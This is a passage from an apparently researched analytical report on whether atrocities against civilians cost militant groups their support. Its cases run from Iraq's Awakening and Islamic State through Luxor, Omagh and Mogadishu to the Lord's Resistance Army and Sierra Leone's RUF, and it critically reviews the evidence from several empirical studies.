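This still leaves open why so many Sunnis changed sides. All 70 interviewees were American or allied officers, who could see what the Sons of Iraq did but knew less about their motives. In Baghdad, Sunnis were also losing ground to Shia militias, and Biddle and colleagues think these losses influenced Sunnis at least as much as how they were faring against the Americans. A man who joined the Sons of Iraq may have hated al-Qaeda in Iraq, which counts as backlash, but he may also have had motives that don't, such as needing the $300 a month or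 wanting American soldiers to protect his street from the militias.

### What civilians did after an armed side killed civilians

The Awakening was a single large event with many possible causes. Bystanders were killed far more often, so the effects of their deaths are easier to isolate. Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) uses weekly data from Iraq's 104 districts, from February 2004 to February 2009, to test whether a change in the number of civilians killed by either side predicted a change in insurgent attacks the following week. It counts only civilians who died in the course of fighting. Whether a stray bullet or bomb fragment hits someone is largely luck, so weeks with more of these deaths should otherwise resemble weeks with fewer.

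They theorize that informing by civilians links the two. Insurgents who kill bystanders should lose more men and weapons to raids and carry out fewer attacks, while Coalition killings should have the opposite effect. The table lists their estimates alongside Shaver and Shapiro's figures for tips, showing the predicted change in the following week for each additional civilian death.

| Civilian killed by | Insurgent attacks per 100,000 people | The same, comparing districts with similar recent violence | Useful tips per province |
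|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents | 0.017 fewer | 0.019 fewer (not statistically significant) | 0.5 more |
| The Coalition | 0.003 more | 0.16 more | 0.8 fewer |

All the estimates are in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect of insurgent killings on attacks is small. The average incident in which insurgents killed civilians left 3.7 dead. Condra and Shapiro's estimate for mixed districts implies that, in a typical one of about 560,000 people, an incident of that size reduced attacks the next week by roughly 0.36, or one attack for every three incidents. Their article gives the figure as 3.6, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The size of the reaction to Coalition killings is uncertain, since one method gives an estimate about 60 times as large as the other.

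Evidence on which types of attack declined supports the theory better. After insurgents killed civilians, they carried out fewer shootings and roadside bombings, which neighbours can often see coming and report, but there was no such fall in mortar and rocket attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away.

Condra and Shapiro found a clear reaction against insurgents only in districts with a mixed population. In Sunni districts, which hosted al-Qaeda in Iraq, the estimate was larger but too imprecise to distinguish a strong reaction from none. Sunnis may have been more willing to forgive insurgents than to forgive foreigners, and a survey experiment in Afghanistan found a similar asymmetry. The study also excludes assassinations and sectarian bombings, so it provides little evidence about the violence for which al-Qaeda in Iraq was most notorious.

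The data on tips support the backlash thesis somewhat more. Shaver and Shapiro estimated larger reactions when they looked only at Sunni and mixed provinces, though these estimates were less certain because there were fewer provinces. They counted only tips that operators had judged useful, because three out of four calls to the national hotline were harassment or death threats, some apparently part of an insurgent effort to block the lines.

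Insurgents could check a phone's outgoing calls at a checkpoint, and they would almost certainly torture and kill anyone they identified as an informer, so some callers probably felt strongly. But the two extra tips after a typical week of insurgent killings were only about 8 percent of the median of 24 useful tips a week, and 1 percent of the mean of 212, which a few very busy provinces pushed up. The data also begin in June 2007, when the surge was well under way and informers had more protection than before.

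### The return as Islamic State

By 2010 al-Qaeda in Iraq, which now called itself the Islamic State of Iraq, had lost most of its senior leaders and nearly all its territory. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi took over the group that May, and four years later his men captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city.

The Sunnis who changed sides in 2006 and 2007 had made a deal with the Americans, not with Iraq's Shia-led government. Many leaders of the Sons of Iraq had asked American commanders to keep Iraqi government forces out of their areas. From October 2008 the government took over paying the group's members. It had promised to give a fifth of them jobs in the security forces and to find civilian work for the rest, but it moved slowly and arrested some of their commanders. American troops left at the end of 2011. A year later, a raid on the bodyguards of a leading Sunni politician set off months of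 protests in Sunni provinces. In April 2013 security forces killed dozens of people at a protest camp in Hawija, and that December they cleared another in Ramadi. Within days Baghdadi's fighters entered the Anbar city of Fallujah.

Many Sunnis did not want the group back, and their earlier anger may have remained, but they no longer had much reason to risk their lives for the government fighting it. Kalyvas would put more weight on control, since the Americans who had protected the tribes were gone and the group had spent years assassinating former Sons of Iraq.

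The fate of the Albu Nimr supports this view. In the autumn of 2014 the tribe, which had made the first failed break with the group ten years earlier, resisted Islamic State around the town of Hit and pleaded with the government for ammunition. Islamic State took the area and, according to the Iraqi government, killed more than 300 members of the tribe. The Albu Nimr were still willing to fight, but they had lost the protection that made the Awakening possible.

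The group's return also had causes other than the government's treatment of Sunnis. The civil war in Syria gave the group a refuge, weapons and recruits, and in July 2013 it freed hundreds of prisoners from Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad. The group might have recovered to some extent even under a fairer government.

### How the atrocities of 2014 mobilised foreign governments

In August 2014 Islamic State attacked the Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq, killing thousands of people and enslaving others. The United States began air strikes on 8 August to protect the Yazidis and the Kurdish city of Erbil. On 19 August Islamic State released a film of the beheading of an American journalist, James Foley, and two weeks later it released one of the murder of his colleague Steven Sotloff. The Washington Post and ABC News asked Americans three times that summer whether they supported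 air strikes against Sunni insurgents in Iraq.

| Poll | What had happened | Support for air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fall of Mosul | 45% |
| 13–17 August | Attack on the Yazidis; first American strikes | 54% |
| 4–7 September | Both beheading films | 71% |

American support for strikes rose by 9 points while the group was conquering cities and massacring Yazidis, and by another 17 in the three weeks that included the two murders. The films probably caused much of the second rise, though Americans may also have been rallying behind a campaign that had already begun. On 10 September President Barack Obama announced that he would extend the strikes to Syria. Later that month, after Islamic State also beheaded a British aid worker, the British parliament voted 524 to 43 to join the campaign in Iraq. About 60 countries had joined the coalition by the end of the year.

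This backlash mobilized Islamic State's opponents, but there was little sign that its supporters were leaving. In September 2014 the CIA raised its estimate of the group's fighters from about 10,000 to between 20,000 and 31,500, and attributed the increase to stronger recruitment after the group's victories and its declaration of a caliphate. The Americans who now wanted air strikes had never supported Islamic State, so their hostility could hurt it only through the US military. With coalition air support, Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces retook Mosul and the group's Syrian capital, Raqqa, in 2017, and captured its last village in March 2019.

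The intervention had begun with air strikes eleven days before the first beheading film, in which Islamic State presented Foley's murder as retaliation for the strikes. But the films made it much easier for Western governments to justify a longer and wider war.

### Did deadly attacks cost Islamic State its followers?

By 2016 Islamic State was using Twitter to spread propaganda and find recruits. In *Do Islamic State's Deadly Attacks Disengage, Deter, or Mobilize Supporters?* (2018), Barceló and Labzina used follower counts to check whether the group lost support after its attacks. The hacker collective Anonymous was reporting accounts linked to the group so that Twitter would suspend them. Each time Anonymous reported an account, Barceló and Labzina recorded its number of followers, collecting data on about 10,500 accounts over 127 days.

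The number of followers is an ambiguous measure of support because people follow such accounts for different reasons. An attack may attract new supporters, but also journalists and opponents who want information. Existing supporters may leave because the killing disgusts them or because they fear that the police are watching. The model predicts that an account has about 137 followers on a day without attacks. If 12 supporters left such an account after a bombing and 5 journalists joined, the count would fall by only 7. A net fall may understate the loss of supporters, and a rise would not show that the group had gained any.

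The number of followers fell after both large attacks in western Europe during the study. It dropped by about 5 percent after the Brussels bombings in March 2016, which killed 32 people besides the bombers, and by about 10 percent after a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice that July and killed 86. Over the whole period, every 100 deaths in Europe were associated with about 5 percent fewer followers for a given account, compared with about 1 percent for 100 deaths elsewhere. The Brussels and Nice results are less certain because Barceló and Labzina used one-sided tests, which count only a fall as evidence. Under the more usual two-sided test, both of their main estimates narrowly miss the 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

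The researchers suggest that disgust explains the fall better than fear does. They reason that if followers had been afraid of the police, the fall would have been larger in countries with powerful security services, and it was not. But they measured the location of the accounts that Anonymous had reported, not of their followers, who could have been anywhere. Only 12 percent of the accounts gave a location, and the researchers had to estimate what kind of country the others were in.

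Some of the missing followers may not have chosen to leave. When Twitter suspends a supporter's account, every account that the supporter followed loses a follower. Barceló and Labzina adjusted for the daily number of suspensions in their own data, but that adjustment would miss suspended followers whom Anonymous had never reported. Even if all the lost followers were real supporters, those who unfollowed were probably the least committed, since unfollowing takes only a click. The study cannot show whether Islamic State lost anyone who would have fought for it or sent it money.

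## Single attacks that turned the public: Luxor, Omagh and Mogadishu

Anger at an armed group usually builds over many killings, so it is hard to tell which of them reduced its support. Sometimes one attack stands out, as with the Amman hotel bombings of 2005. The attacks in Luxor, Omagh and Mogadishu each caused public outrage that can be dated to the day, so we can compare what each group was doing before and after.

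| | Luxor, 1997 | Omagh, 1998 | Mogadishu, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya | Real IRA | Al-Shabaab |
| Dead | 62 | 29 | At least 587 |
| Public reaction | Protests in Egypt | Condemnation even by other Irish republicans; harsher laws | A march by thousands; desertions |
| What the group did next | No more large attacks; all its leaders backed a ceasefire after 16 months | Suspended operations after three days; resumed attacks by 2000 | Stayed silent; carried out fewer suicide bombings for about two years |
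| Some years later | Renounced violence in print from 2002 | About 100 members in 2008; merged into the New IRA in 2012 | Held about 30 percent of Somalia in 2026 |

### Targeting errors

Researchers call such attacks targeting errors. START's *VEO ‘targeting errors’ can lead to erosion of popular support* (2012) takes the idea from Audrey Cronin, who argues that a group loses support when it attacks a target that its own constituents consider illegitimate. The attack need not be indiscriminate. One of her examples is the Red Brigades' targeted murder of Aldo Moro, a popular Italian politician. Another is the Basque separatist group ETA's 1978 bombing of a nuclear power plant's construction site, which killed at least two people. Basques protested in the streets. Laura Dugan and colleagues add two Armenian groups that fell apart after a 1983 attack on Orly airport in Paris, which may have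 lost them the sympathy of Armenians abroad.

START rates the evidence that targeting errors reduce support for a group as fairly strong, because both quantitative and qualitative studies suggest that they do. But a group can survive long after losing support. ETA fought on for three decades after the protests of 1978. The examples are also unrepresentative, because researchers chose them for the outrage that followed and left out attacks that did the perpetrators no harm.

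### Luxor: an attack during a ceasefire

Al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya (the Islamic Group) was Egypt's largest militant organisation and wanted to replace President Hosni Mubarak's government with an Islamic state. By official count, its war with the state killed 471 of its members, 401 members of the security forces, 306 Egyptian civilians and 97 tourists between 1992 and 1996. On 17 November 1997, six men posing as police officers entered the Temple of Hatshepsut, near Luxor, and killed 58 foreign tourists and four Egyptians.

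The group's jailed leaders had tried to end its campaign four months before the massacre, so the outrage may not be what ended it. On 5 July a defendant at a military trial read out a statement in which six of the leaders declared a unilateral ceasefire. The Irish Times' *Egypt set to accept rehabilitation of militants* reports that the government rejected the offer as a ploy, but it mistakenly puts the massacre before the offer, which makes the ceasefire look like a response to the killings.

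The group was also losing by then. On the day of the massacre, Alterman (1997) wrote in *The Luxor Shootout and Egypt's Armed Islamist Opposition* that as recently as September, many observers had thought the government had won. The security forces had held as many as 30,000 people at a time in the mid-1990s.

The leaders abroad had not agreed to the ceasefire. According to The Irish Times' *Rifts among militants increase the risks*, they said they trusted the prisoners but suggested the government might be behind the statement. START's *Al-Gama'at Al-Islamiyya (IG) Narrative* describes the massacre as retaliation against the ceasefire by a faction under Rifa'i Taha, who headed the leadership abroad. In another account, the attackers were hiding in a remote part of southern Egypt, had not heard about the ceasefire and were carrying out an order from 1996. Amnesty International (1998) noted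 that leaders abroad had explained other attacks similarly, saying the men responsible were cut off from them. Fighters in hiding may well have been out of touch, but the explanation also suited leaders who wanted to avoid blame.

Egyptians had practical as well as moral reasons to be angry. Tourism officials estimated that the attack cost the country half of its usual $3.7 billion in tourism revenue in 1998, according to *Jamaat al-Islamiyya*, by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Visitor numbers took about two years to recover.

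The massacre probably mainly affected the argument inside the group. Taha claimed responsibility for it, while the jailed leaders and those in Europe condemned it. Taha lost his post to Mustafa Hamza, who supported the ceasefire, and on 28 March 1999 the leaders in Egypt and abroad endorsed the ceasefire unconditionally. The outrage made it harder to argue for more fighting, though arrests and exhaustion could have had the same effect in the 16 months after the massacre. Omar Ashour, whom START cites, thinks that Luxor helped turn the group away from violence. It can have been only a contributing cause, since the most senior leaders had already decided to stop.

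In January 2002 the group published four books explaining why its violence had been wrong. More than 20 had appeared by 2010, according to MERIP's *What Does the Gama‘a Islamiyya Want Now* (2010). The leaders also apologised in a state-run magazine, condemned al-Qaeda and, as Dawn reported in 2003, gave up the idea that they had to take power to make Egypt more devout.

The leaders who wrote these books had something to gain from them, since prisoners who hoped for release had good reason to say their theology had been wrong. The state eventually released about 12,000 members, according to Al-Monitor (2015). *Ideological reorientation and counterterrorism* treats such changes of belief as the aim of a government strategy. Whatever the leaders' motives, the change lasted. A few dissatisfied members joined al-Qaeda, but the organisation did not go back to war, and it accepted electoral politics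 after Egypt's 2011 uprising.

### Omagh: a ceasefire to regroup

The Real IRA was nine months old when it bombed Omagh. Its leader, Michael McKevitt, had been in charge of the Provisional IRA's weapons and left that group because it had chosen peace talks. The research database Mapping Militants puts the Real IRA's size in 1998 at 100 to 200 members.

On the afternoon of Saturday 1 August 1998, the Real IRA exploded a 500-pound car bomb in Banbridge, a mainly Protestant town in Northern Ireland, after giving a 20-minute warning. The bomb injured 35 people. On the afternoon of Saturday 15 August, the group left a bomb of the same size in Omagh. This time the callers who phoned in the warning gave the wrong location, and the police moved people towards the bomb. It killed 29 people, including a woman pregnant with twins.

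The group had used nearly the same method in both towns, so bad warnings explain much of the difference in deaths. Omagh's location also made the deaths more damaging to the group. Most people in the town were Catholic, and the council's chairman was from Sinn Féin, the Provisional IRA's political wing, so the dead included people the Real IRA claimed to represent. They died four months after the Good Friday Agreement, when many people in Northern Ireland hoped the killing was over.

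Both forms of backlash followed. A former member recalled that recruits and support stopped coming. McKevitt and his wife had to leave their home in Dundalk, across the border. The Provisional IRA sent men to the homes of about 60 members and associates to warn them against further attacks. The British and Irish governments rushed through new laws, one of which let Irish courts treat a suspect's refusal to answer questions as evidence.

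Three days after the bombing, the Real IRA suspended operations. Magill's *Inside The Real IRA* reports that several members had argued for a ceasefire at a secret meeting in Dundalk. The group declared a full ceasefire on 8 September. The Independent reported that security officials thought its seven-man ruling council had genuinely given up.

The officials were mistaken, at least about the organisation as a whole. A leading member later told journalists that the ceasefire was meant to give it time to regroup. Men who had gone back to bombing were unlikely to admit that they had once meant to stop, so the council may have been less united than this account implies. But the group did use the pause to bring in weapons from the Balkans. In October 1999 Irish police raided one of its training camps and were surprised by the number of teenagers there.

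The Real IRA chose its targets more carefully after it resumed its campaign. The Irish Times' *Dissident republicans pool resources* reported about a dozen early attacks in Northern Ireland, none of which killed or seriously injured anyone. In London, the group fired a missile at the headquarters of the intelligence agency MI6 in September 2000 and bombed the BBC the following March. The group killed no one in the renewed campaign until August 2002, when a bomb aimed at an army base in Derry killed a civilian worker.

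*The internal brakes on violent escalation* (2018), a study of why militants limit their own violence, distinguishes strategic reasons from moral ones. The Real IRA's reasons for restraint seem to have been mostly strategic. Its leaders thought another attack like Omagh would finish the group, and as late as 2008 a spokesman said that wars do not end because civilians die in them.

According to START's summary, Cronin says the Real IRA never recovered from the Omagh bombing. The group did not regain its early momentum, and in October 2002 dozens of its prisoners called on it to disband. But it lasted for 14 years after the bombing. It killed two soldiers at a barracks in 2009, and in 2012 it merged with other groups to form the New IRA, which had an estimated 250 to 300 members.

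Infiltration also caused much of the damage to the organisation. David Rupert, an American businessman working as an informer, reached the top of the group and became the main witness against McKevitt, who received a 20-year sentence in 2003. Outrage over Omagh contributed to his conviction too, because the legislation that followed the bombing introduced one of his offences, directing terrorism, into Irish law.

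### Mogadishu: fewer suicide bombings, for a while

Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, is far larger than the Real IRA and governs territory. On 14 October 2017, guards in Mogadishu stopped a truck carrying about two tonnes of explosives at Zoobe junction during rush hour. The truck was probably heading for the airport compound, which housed the United Nations and several embassies. The driver crashed through a barrier and detonated the explosives beside a fuel tanker. Long War Journal's *Somalia suffers worst month on record for suicide bombings* (2023) gives a death toll of at least 587.

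The next day thousands of people marched through the city wearing red ribbons around their heads, and many chanted slogans against al-Shabaab. The group has never claimed the bombing. In The Conversation's *Public outrage deters Al-Shabaab more than counter-terror efforts*, the political scientist Mohammed Ibrahim Shire attributes the group's silence to unease among senior members about the number of dead. He also reports that 54 fighters deserted in one day, and that an explosives expert who defected said the casualties had affected him.

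Al-Shabaab had faced similar criticism before. In 2009 it bombed a graduation ceremony for medical students at Mogadishu's Shamo Hotel. According to Shire and Hersi's *Brothers in arms*, Osama bin Laden rebuked the group. Al-Shabaab kept quiet about that attack as well, and went on attacking hotels and restaurants.

Shire (2020), in *How do leadership decapitation and targeting error affect suicide bombings*, claims that outrage restrained al-Shabaab more than the loss of its leader, Ahmed Abdi Godane, did. He compared the group's suicide bombings after the American drone strike that killed Godane in September 2014 with those after the Zoobe bombing, using the Global Terrorism Database and news reports in English and Somali.

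| Period | Suicide bombings | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| From Godane's death to September 2017 | 91 | 2.5 |
| 28 months after the Zoobe bombing | 30 | 1.1 |

The rate nearly doubled after Godane's death and fell by more than half after Zoobe. Shire's own figure of a 46 percent fall covers only the first two years. The decline was steepest in places where civilians gather, as one would expect if the group was trying to avoid another massacre.

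This comparison covers two events in one country, and other things changed at the same time. CFR's *Conflict With Al-Shabaab in Somalia* notes that American air strikes peaked under President Donald Trump, who took office in 2017, so the strikes may have caused part of the later fall. It also says African Union troops had mostly stayed in their bases since 2016, which may have made bombings easier after Godane's death.

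Suicide bombings are also only one of al-Shabaab's tactics. *Mogadishu VBIED Attacks* (2019), a report by the security firm Vates Corp, counted 28 bomb incidents of all kinds in the city in March 2019, the most in any month since January 2017, and attributed all but one to al-Shabaab. The group may have switched to smaller bombs, which would still be restraint, although residents would have heard more explosions than before.

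The decline did not last. In 2022 another attack killed more than 100 people at the same place. In September 2023 Long War Journal counted at least 14 completed or attempted suicide bombings in Somalia, more than in any month since al-Shabaab began using them in 2006. It attributes the record to a government offensive that had lost momentum and to the withdrawal of African Union troops.

A 2022 clan revolt in central Somalia weakened al-Shabaab more than the march in Mogadishu had. The marchers lived in a city the government already held, but the clans could take territory from the group. Al-Shabaab had increased taxes and repression during a severe drought, and clan militias, with government support, drove it out of areas it had held for over a decade. These gains depended on government forces that could not hold them. Mahmood describes in *Al-Shabaab Recaptures Key Town, While Mogadishu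 Struggles to Regain the Upper Hand* how the group retook Moqokori in July 2025 after a two-month campaign.

In the year to March 2026, al-Shabaab's leadership was intact and the group controlled about 30 percent of Somalia, according to *Al-Shabaab control areas, presence and influence*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). It also ran courts that people used where the state was weak. At the end of October 2026, it was fighting the army in Lower Shabelle, the region around the capital. Both sides claimed to have inflicted heavy losses, according to allAfrica's *Somali Govt, Al-Shabaab Claim High Casualties in Heavy Fighting* (2026). The United States plans to end its logistical support for the African Union mission after December, so the mission may collapse.

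### Why only one of the groups stopped for good

Outrage can help leaders who want peace to win an argument, but in these cases it did not create such leaders. Al-Gama'a already had senior leaders who wanted to stop, and the outrage over Luxor strengthened them against their opponents. The Real IRA's founders had left the Provisional IRA because they wanted to go on fighting. Some of them wavered after Omagh, but those who wanted to continue prevailed. In al-Shabaab, the unease over the Zoobe bombing seems to have been about the choice of target, and there is no sign that its leaders considered ending the war.

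A rival that offers another way to pursue the same goal can draw away a militant group's supporters. Irish republicans disgusted by Omagh could still work for a united Ireland through Sinn Féin, which helps explain why the Real IRA stayed small. But the group's remaining members had already rejected that option, so it gave them little reason to stop. Egypt's government did not offer al-Gama'a a real chance to compete for power, but it could release the group's imprisoned members. Somalia's government announced an amnesty for al-Shabaab's fighters in August 2023. An amnesty gives individual fighters a way to leave, but it offers little to commanders who already run courts and collect taxes.

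A militant group can outlast public anger more easily if its income does not depend on public support. Irish police estimated that the Real IRA raised £40 million in its first five years, which would be £40,000 a year per member for a group of 200. Much of the money came from smuggling fuel and tobacco, and the buyers did not need to support the cause. Some came from donors who presumably supported it.

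Al-Shabaab taxes traffic at its roadblocks. The EUAA's *Checkpoints and road security* reports that the group charges fixed amounts, while travellers at government checkpoints regularly pay bribes that vary. A driver could hate the group for the Zoobe bombing and still prefer to travel on its roads. But the group must control the roads to collect this income, and taxing people too heavily can threaten that control, as it did when the clans revolted in 2022.

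## Groups that could do without civilian goodwill: the Lord's Resistance Army, Sierra Leone's rebels and the Taliban

Some rebels depend even less on goodwill than al-Shabaab does, because they get nearly everything they need from people they coerce, from minerals or from a foreign government. If backlash worked only by reducing civilian support, these groups could kill civilians without doing themselves much harm. Uganda's Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) comes close to fitting that prediction, because it fought on for decades with hardly any willing supporters. Sierra Leone's Revolutionary United Front (RUF) had diamonds and a foreign patron but lost. The Taliban caused most of the civilian deaths in the later years of the Afghan war and then won it, though they may have kept more goodwill than those deaths suggest.

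### Where the money comes from

Page Fortna, who found that rebels who use terrorism rarely win, has also studied why only some use it. In *Don't Bite the Hand That Feeds* (2018), she, Nicholas Lotito and Michael Rubin argue that it depends partly on who funds them. A group that lives on contributions from local people risks losing that income if it disgusts them, while a group that sells diamonds or drugs, or has a foreign backer, does not run this risk. To test this, they matched recorded terrorist attacks to rebel groups in civil wars and compared groups with different sources of funds. Groups that lived on lootable resources (goods that are easy to extract and carry) did use more terrorism.

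In *Empirical Analysis*, a chapter on how rebels' finances affect their use of terrorism, Belgioioso looks at how deadly the terrorism is and gets a different result for resources. Groups with outside backers carried out deadlier terrorism, and the difference was similar whether the backers were foreign states or non-state actors. But she could not distinguish the effect of natural resources from that of local support. One possible reason is that groups need people to dig diamonds or grow poppies, and a group that needs thousands of farmers to plant a crop has some reason not to terrorise them.

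Jeremy Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* (2007) explains how rebels treat civilians by looking first at whom they recruit. A rebel leader without money can offer only promises, so the people who join tend to believe in the cause, and they have to bargain with villagers for food. A leader who can pay recruits immediately attracts people who want the money. They are harder to discipline, and they can take what they want from villagers.

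Weinstein compared four rebel organisations in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. Uganda's National Resistance Army began with a few dozen men, depended on villagers north of the capital and mostly treated them well. Mozambique's Renamo, supplied by Rhodesia and then South Africa, conscripted and killed civilians on a large scale. In Peru, he treated two branches of Shining Path separately and found less discipline in the Upper Huallaga valley, where the party lived on the coca trade. His statistical test is less convincing than these comparisons. Lacking better data, he used total combat-related deaths, a poor measure of how many civilians the rebels killed, and his model had no measure of a group's social ties.

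Renamo also shows that such groups can have supporters. It became a political party after the 1992 peace agreement and won about 38 percent of the parliamentary vote in 1994. Many people in central Mozambique disliked the government more than they disliked Renamo.

Foreign backers differ in how much abuse they will tolerate. In *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) agree with Weinstein that foreign money weakens a group's incentive to win civilians over, but argue that some sponsors care about atrocities. They tested this with data on foreign support for rebels and rebel violence against civilians, and found that groups were much less likely to attack civilians if their sponsors were democracies with strong human rights lobbies. The researchers also expected groups with several sponsors to be more abusive than groups with one, because no single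 state could then restrain the group by threatening to withdraw its support.

In *Arming the Opposition*, Wood explains how the restraint might work. Human rights organisations embarrass the sponsor's government, and voters or legislators then make the aid politically difficult to continue. Contra abuses in Nicaragua led the US Congress to prohibit military aid, although the Reagan administration went on funding the contras in secret. Democracies may also choose less brutal clients in the first place, in which case the sponsor's influence would explain less of their restraint. Mehrl, in a doctoral thesis, adds that the terms of the support matter. He compared two types of arrangement that give the sponsor different degrees of control. One led to more combat deaths but no more rebel violence against civilians, while the other led to more violence against civilians but no more combat deaths.

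A group with a foreign patron may therefore still have to worry about public opinion in the patron's country. Sudan's government backed the LRA and Liberia's backed the RUF, and in both countries voters and human rights lobbies had little power to object.

### The Lord's Resistance Army: recruits by abduction

The NRA took power in Uganda in January 1986 and sent soldiers into the north, the home of many of the troops it had defeated. They robbed and killed members of the region's main ethnic group, the Acholi. The NRA had behaved much better among villagers it depended on, which suggests that its earlier restraint did not come only from the character of its recruits. Several revolts followed in the north. Joseph Kony, a young Acholi who said that spirits spoke through him, gathered their remnants into the group that became the LRA.

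Some Acholi sympathised with Kony at first, but most did not join him. In the early 1990s the government organised villagers into "arrow groups", named after the weapons many of them carried. The LRA responded by killing suspected collaborators and cutting off people's hands, ears and lips. The army did not protect the villagers, and the arrow groups collapsed. Like the first tribal revolts in Anbar, the arrow groups were a real backlash, but the rebels could suppress them because nobody defended their members.

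Peace talks failed in early 1994, and about the same time Sudan began giving the LRA weapons, food and bases in what is now South Sudan. Sudan's government was retaliating against Uganda for helping southern Sudanese rebels. From then on, the LRA needed very little voluntary support from the Acholi. In April 1995 it killed more than 200 people in the town of Atiak.

The LRA got most of its fighters by abducting them. Estimates of the number abducted range from roughly 50,000 to 80,000, many of them children, though the group kept a large share only for days or weeks as porters. Commanders forced some captives to beat or kill others, and told captives that if they went home, the army would shoot them and their families would reject them. *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (Beber and Blattman 2013) uses a survey of young people in northern Uganda to explain why the group preferred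 adolescents. Younger children made poor fighters, while adults were harder to mislead and quicker to escape. Dominic Ongwen, whom the LRA abducted as a boy on his way to school, rose to command a brigade. The International Criminal Court convicted him of war crimes in 2021.

Most abductees eventually got away, so the LRA had to keep taking more. A group that abducts 100 people a month and loses a fifth of its members every month, mostly through escape, would settle at 500 members. Civilian hatred wouldn't reduce the number of abductees, because none of them volunteered. But if the group had to retreat to a thinly populated forest where it could abduct only 10 people a month, it would shrink to about 80 members within a year. A group with loyal volunteers would shrink far more slowly after losing its supply of recruits.

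The Acholi hated what the LRA did to them but had few ways to act on it. From 1996 the government moved them into camps, which it guarded badly. By 2005 more than 1.5 million people lived in camps across the north, and many were dying of disease. Many Acholi also blamed the government for their situation. The LRA's fighters were often their own abducted sons and daughters, whom an offensive might kill. Acholi religious leaders therefore campaigned for talks and for an amnesty, which parliament granted in 2000. More than 12,000 former LRA members have used it.

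Outside Acholi areas, people organised more successfully against the LRA. When it moved into the eastern region of Teso in 2003, local men formed a militia, the Arrow Boys, which helped to drive it out within about a year. The government gave the militia rifles, whereas the arrow groups of the early 1990s had mostly lacked guns, and few of the men in Teso had relatives in the LRA.

The larger decline began in March 2002, when Sudan let the Ugandan army attack the LRA's bases there. Sudan wanted better relations with the United States, which had listed the LRA as a terrorist organisation after the September 11 attacks. At first this made things worse for civilians, because the LRA went back into Uganda and abducted people to replace its losses. After Sudan's government made peace with the southern rebels in January 2005, it had less reason to support the LRA and no longer controlled the area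 where the bases were. Kony moved to a national park in the Democratic Republic of Congo and sent negotiators to peace talks, but he never signed the final agreement. Ugandan troops attacked his camps in December 2008, and over the following weeks the LRA killed hundreds of Congolese villagers.

After that, small bands of fighters moved through the forests of Congo, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. American advisers arrived in 2011 to help the Ugandan army find them. Aircraft dropped leaflets, and radio stations broadcast messages from former fighters who had gone home safely. Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, compared areas with stronger and weaker reception and found that the broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths. The group kept abducting local people but rarely promoted them to the core of Ugandan fighters, so it could not replace the veterans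 who died or left. The group shrank from perhaps 800 fighters in 2008 to about 100 in 2017, when the Americans and Ugandans ended their search. Kony was still free in November 2025, when the International Criminal Court confirmed charges against him in his absence.

The defections hurt the group, but they are poor evidence that it lost support, since most of the people who left had never supported it. They had usually wanted to go home from the start, and the amnesty and the broadcasts made them less afraid to try.

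### Sierra Leone: diamonds, militias and foreign armies

The RUF entered Sierra Leone from Liberia in March 1991. Charles Taylor, the Liberian warlord who became president in 1997, supplied many of its first fighters. The RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, promised to overthrow a corrupt one-party government, and some poor young people in the east had reason to listen. But the RUF was soon abducting most of its recruits. When Weinstein and Macartan Humphreys later surveyed former fighters, the great majority of RUF members said they had been forced to join.

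Sierra Leone's diamonds lie near the surface in river gravel, so people can mine them with shovels and sieves. The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) forced captives and civilians to dig and traded many of the stones for weapons through Liberia. A United Nations panel estimated in 2000 that the group earned between $25 million and $125 million a year from diamonds. Even the low estimate was enough to buy many rifles, and the RUF could earn this money without popular support.

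Civilians had little reason to trust the army either. Soldiers looted villages and sometimes colluded with the rebels, and people called them "sobels", soldiers by day and rebels by night. In the south and east, communities turned to the Kamajors, traditional Mende hunters, and initiated thousands of young men into their ranks. These militias, which later became the Civil Defence Forces, knew the forest paths as well as the rebels did. As in Peru's Tulumayo valley, people took up arms before they could count on the state, which makes this strong evidence of backlash. The RUF had few willing supporters to lose, so nearly all of the damage to it came from people who had never supported it.

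The militias had help in beating the RUF. In 1995, with the rebels close to the capital, Freetown, the government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company. Its men, probably fewer than 200 at any one time, had helicopters and good radios. Together with the army, they drove the rebels away from Freetown and retook the diamond fields of Kono within months. The RUF tried to stop the 1996 election by cutting off people's hands, but many people voted anyway. That autumn the Kamajors and Executive Outcomes overran several of the RUF's main camps, and Sankoh signed a peace agreement in November.

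The company left in early 1997, as the agreement required. In May soldiers overthrew the elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, and invited the RUF to share power. The Kamajors went on fighting the new regime in the countryside, but it took a Nigerian-led West African force to remove it, in February 1998. The rebels returned to Freetown in January 1999 and killed thousands of people there. By July, eight years of atrocities had brought Sankoh close to winning. Nigeria was tired of the war, and Kabbah accepted a deal that gave Sankoh the rank of vice-president and the chairmanship of a commission in charge of the country's minerals.

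The RUF lost this position by fighting too many opponents at once. In May 2000 it took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage. When thousands marched to Sankoh's house in Freetown, his guards shot into the crowd. He was in custody within ten days. Britain sent troops to secure the capital, and the UN force grew to 17,500. From September the RUF and Taylor's forces also attacked towns in neighbouring Guinea. The Guinean army responded with artillery and helicopters, and Sierra Leonean militiamen attacked from the ground. In 2001 the UN banned Liberian diamond exports, which made Taylor a less useful partner. The RUF disarmed that year, and the government declared the war over in January 2002.

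About 24,000 people registered as former RUF members and about 37,000 as militia members. Both counts are probably too high, because registering brought benefits, but they give some idea of how many people had organised against the rebels. In the election of May 2002, the RUF's party won about 2 percent of the vote, far less than Renamo had won in Mozambique. Lack of popular support had hardly hurt the RUF as an army, but it left the group with little political strength once it could no longer fight.

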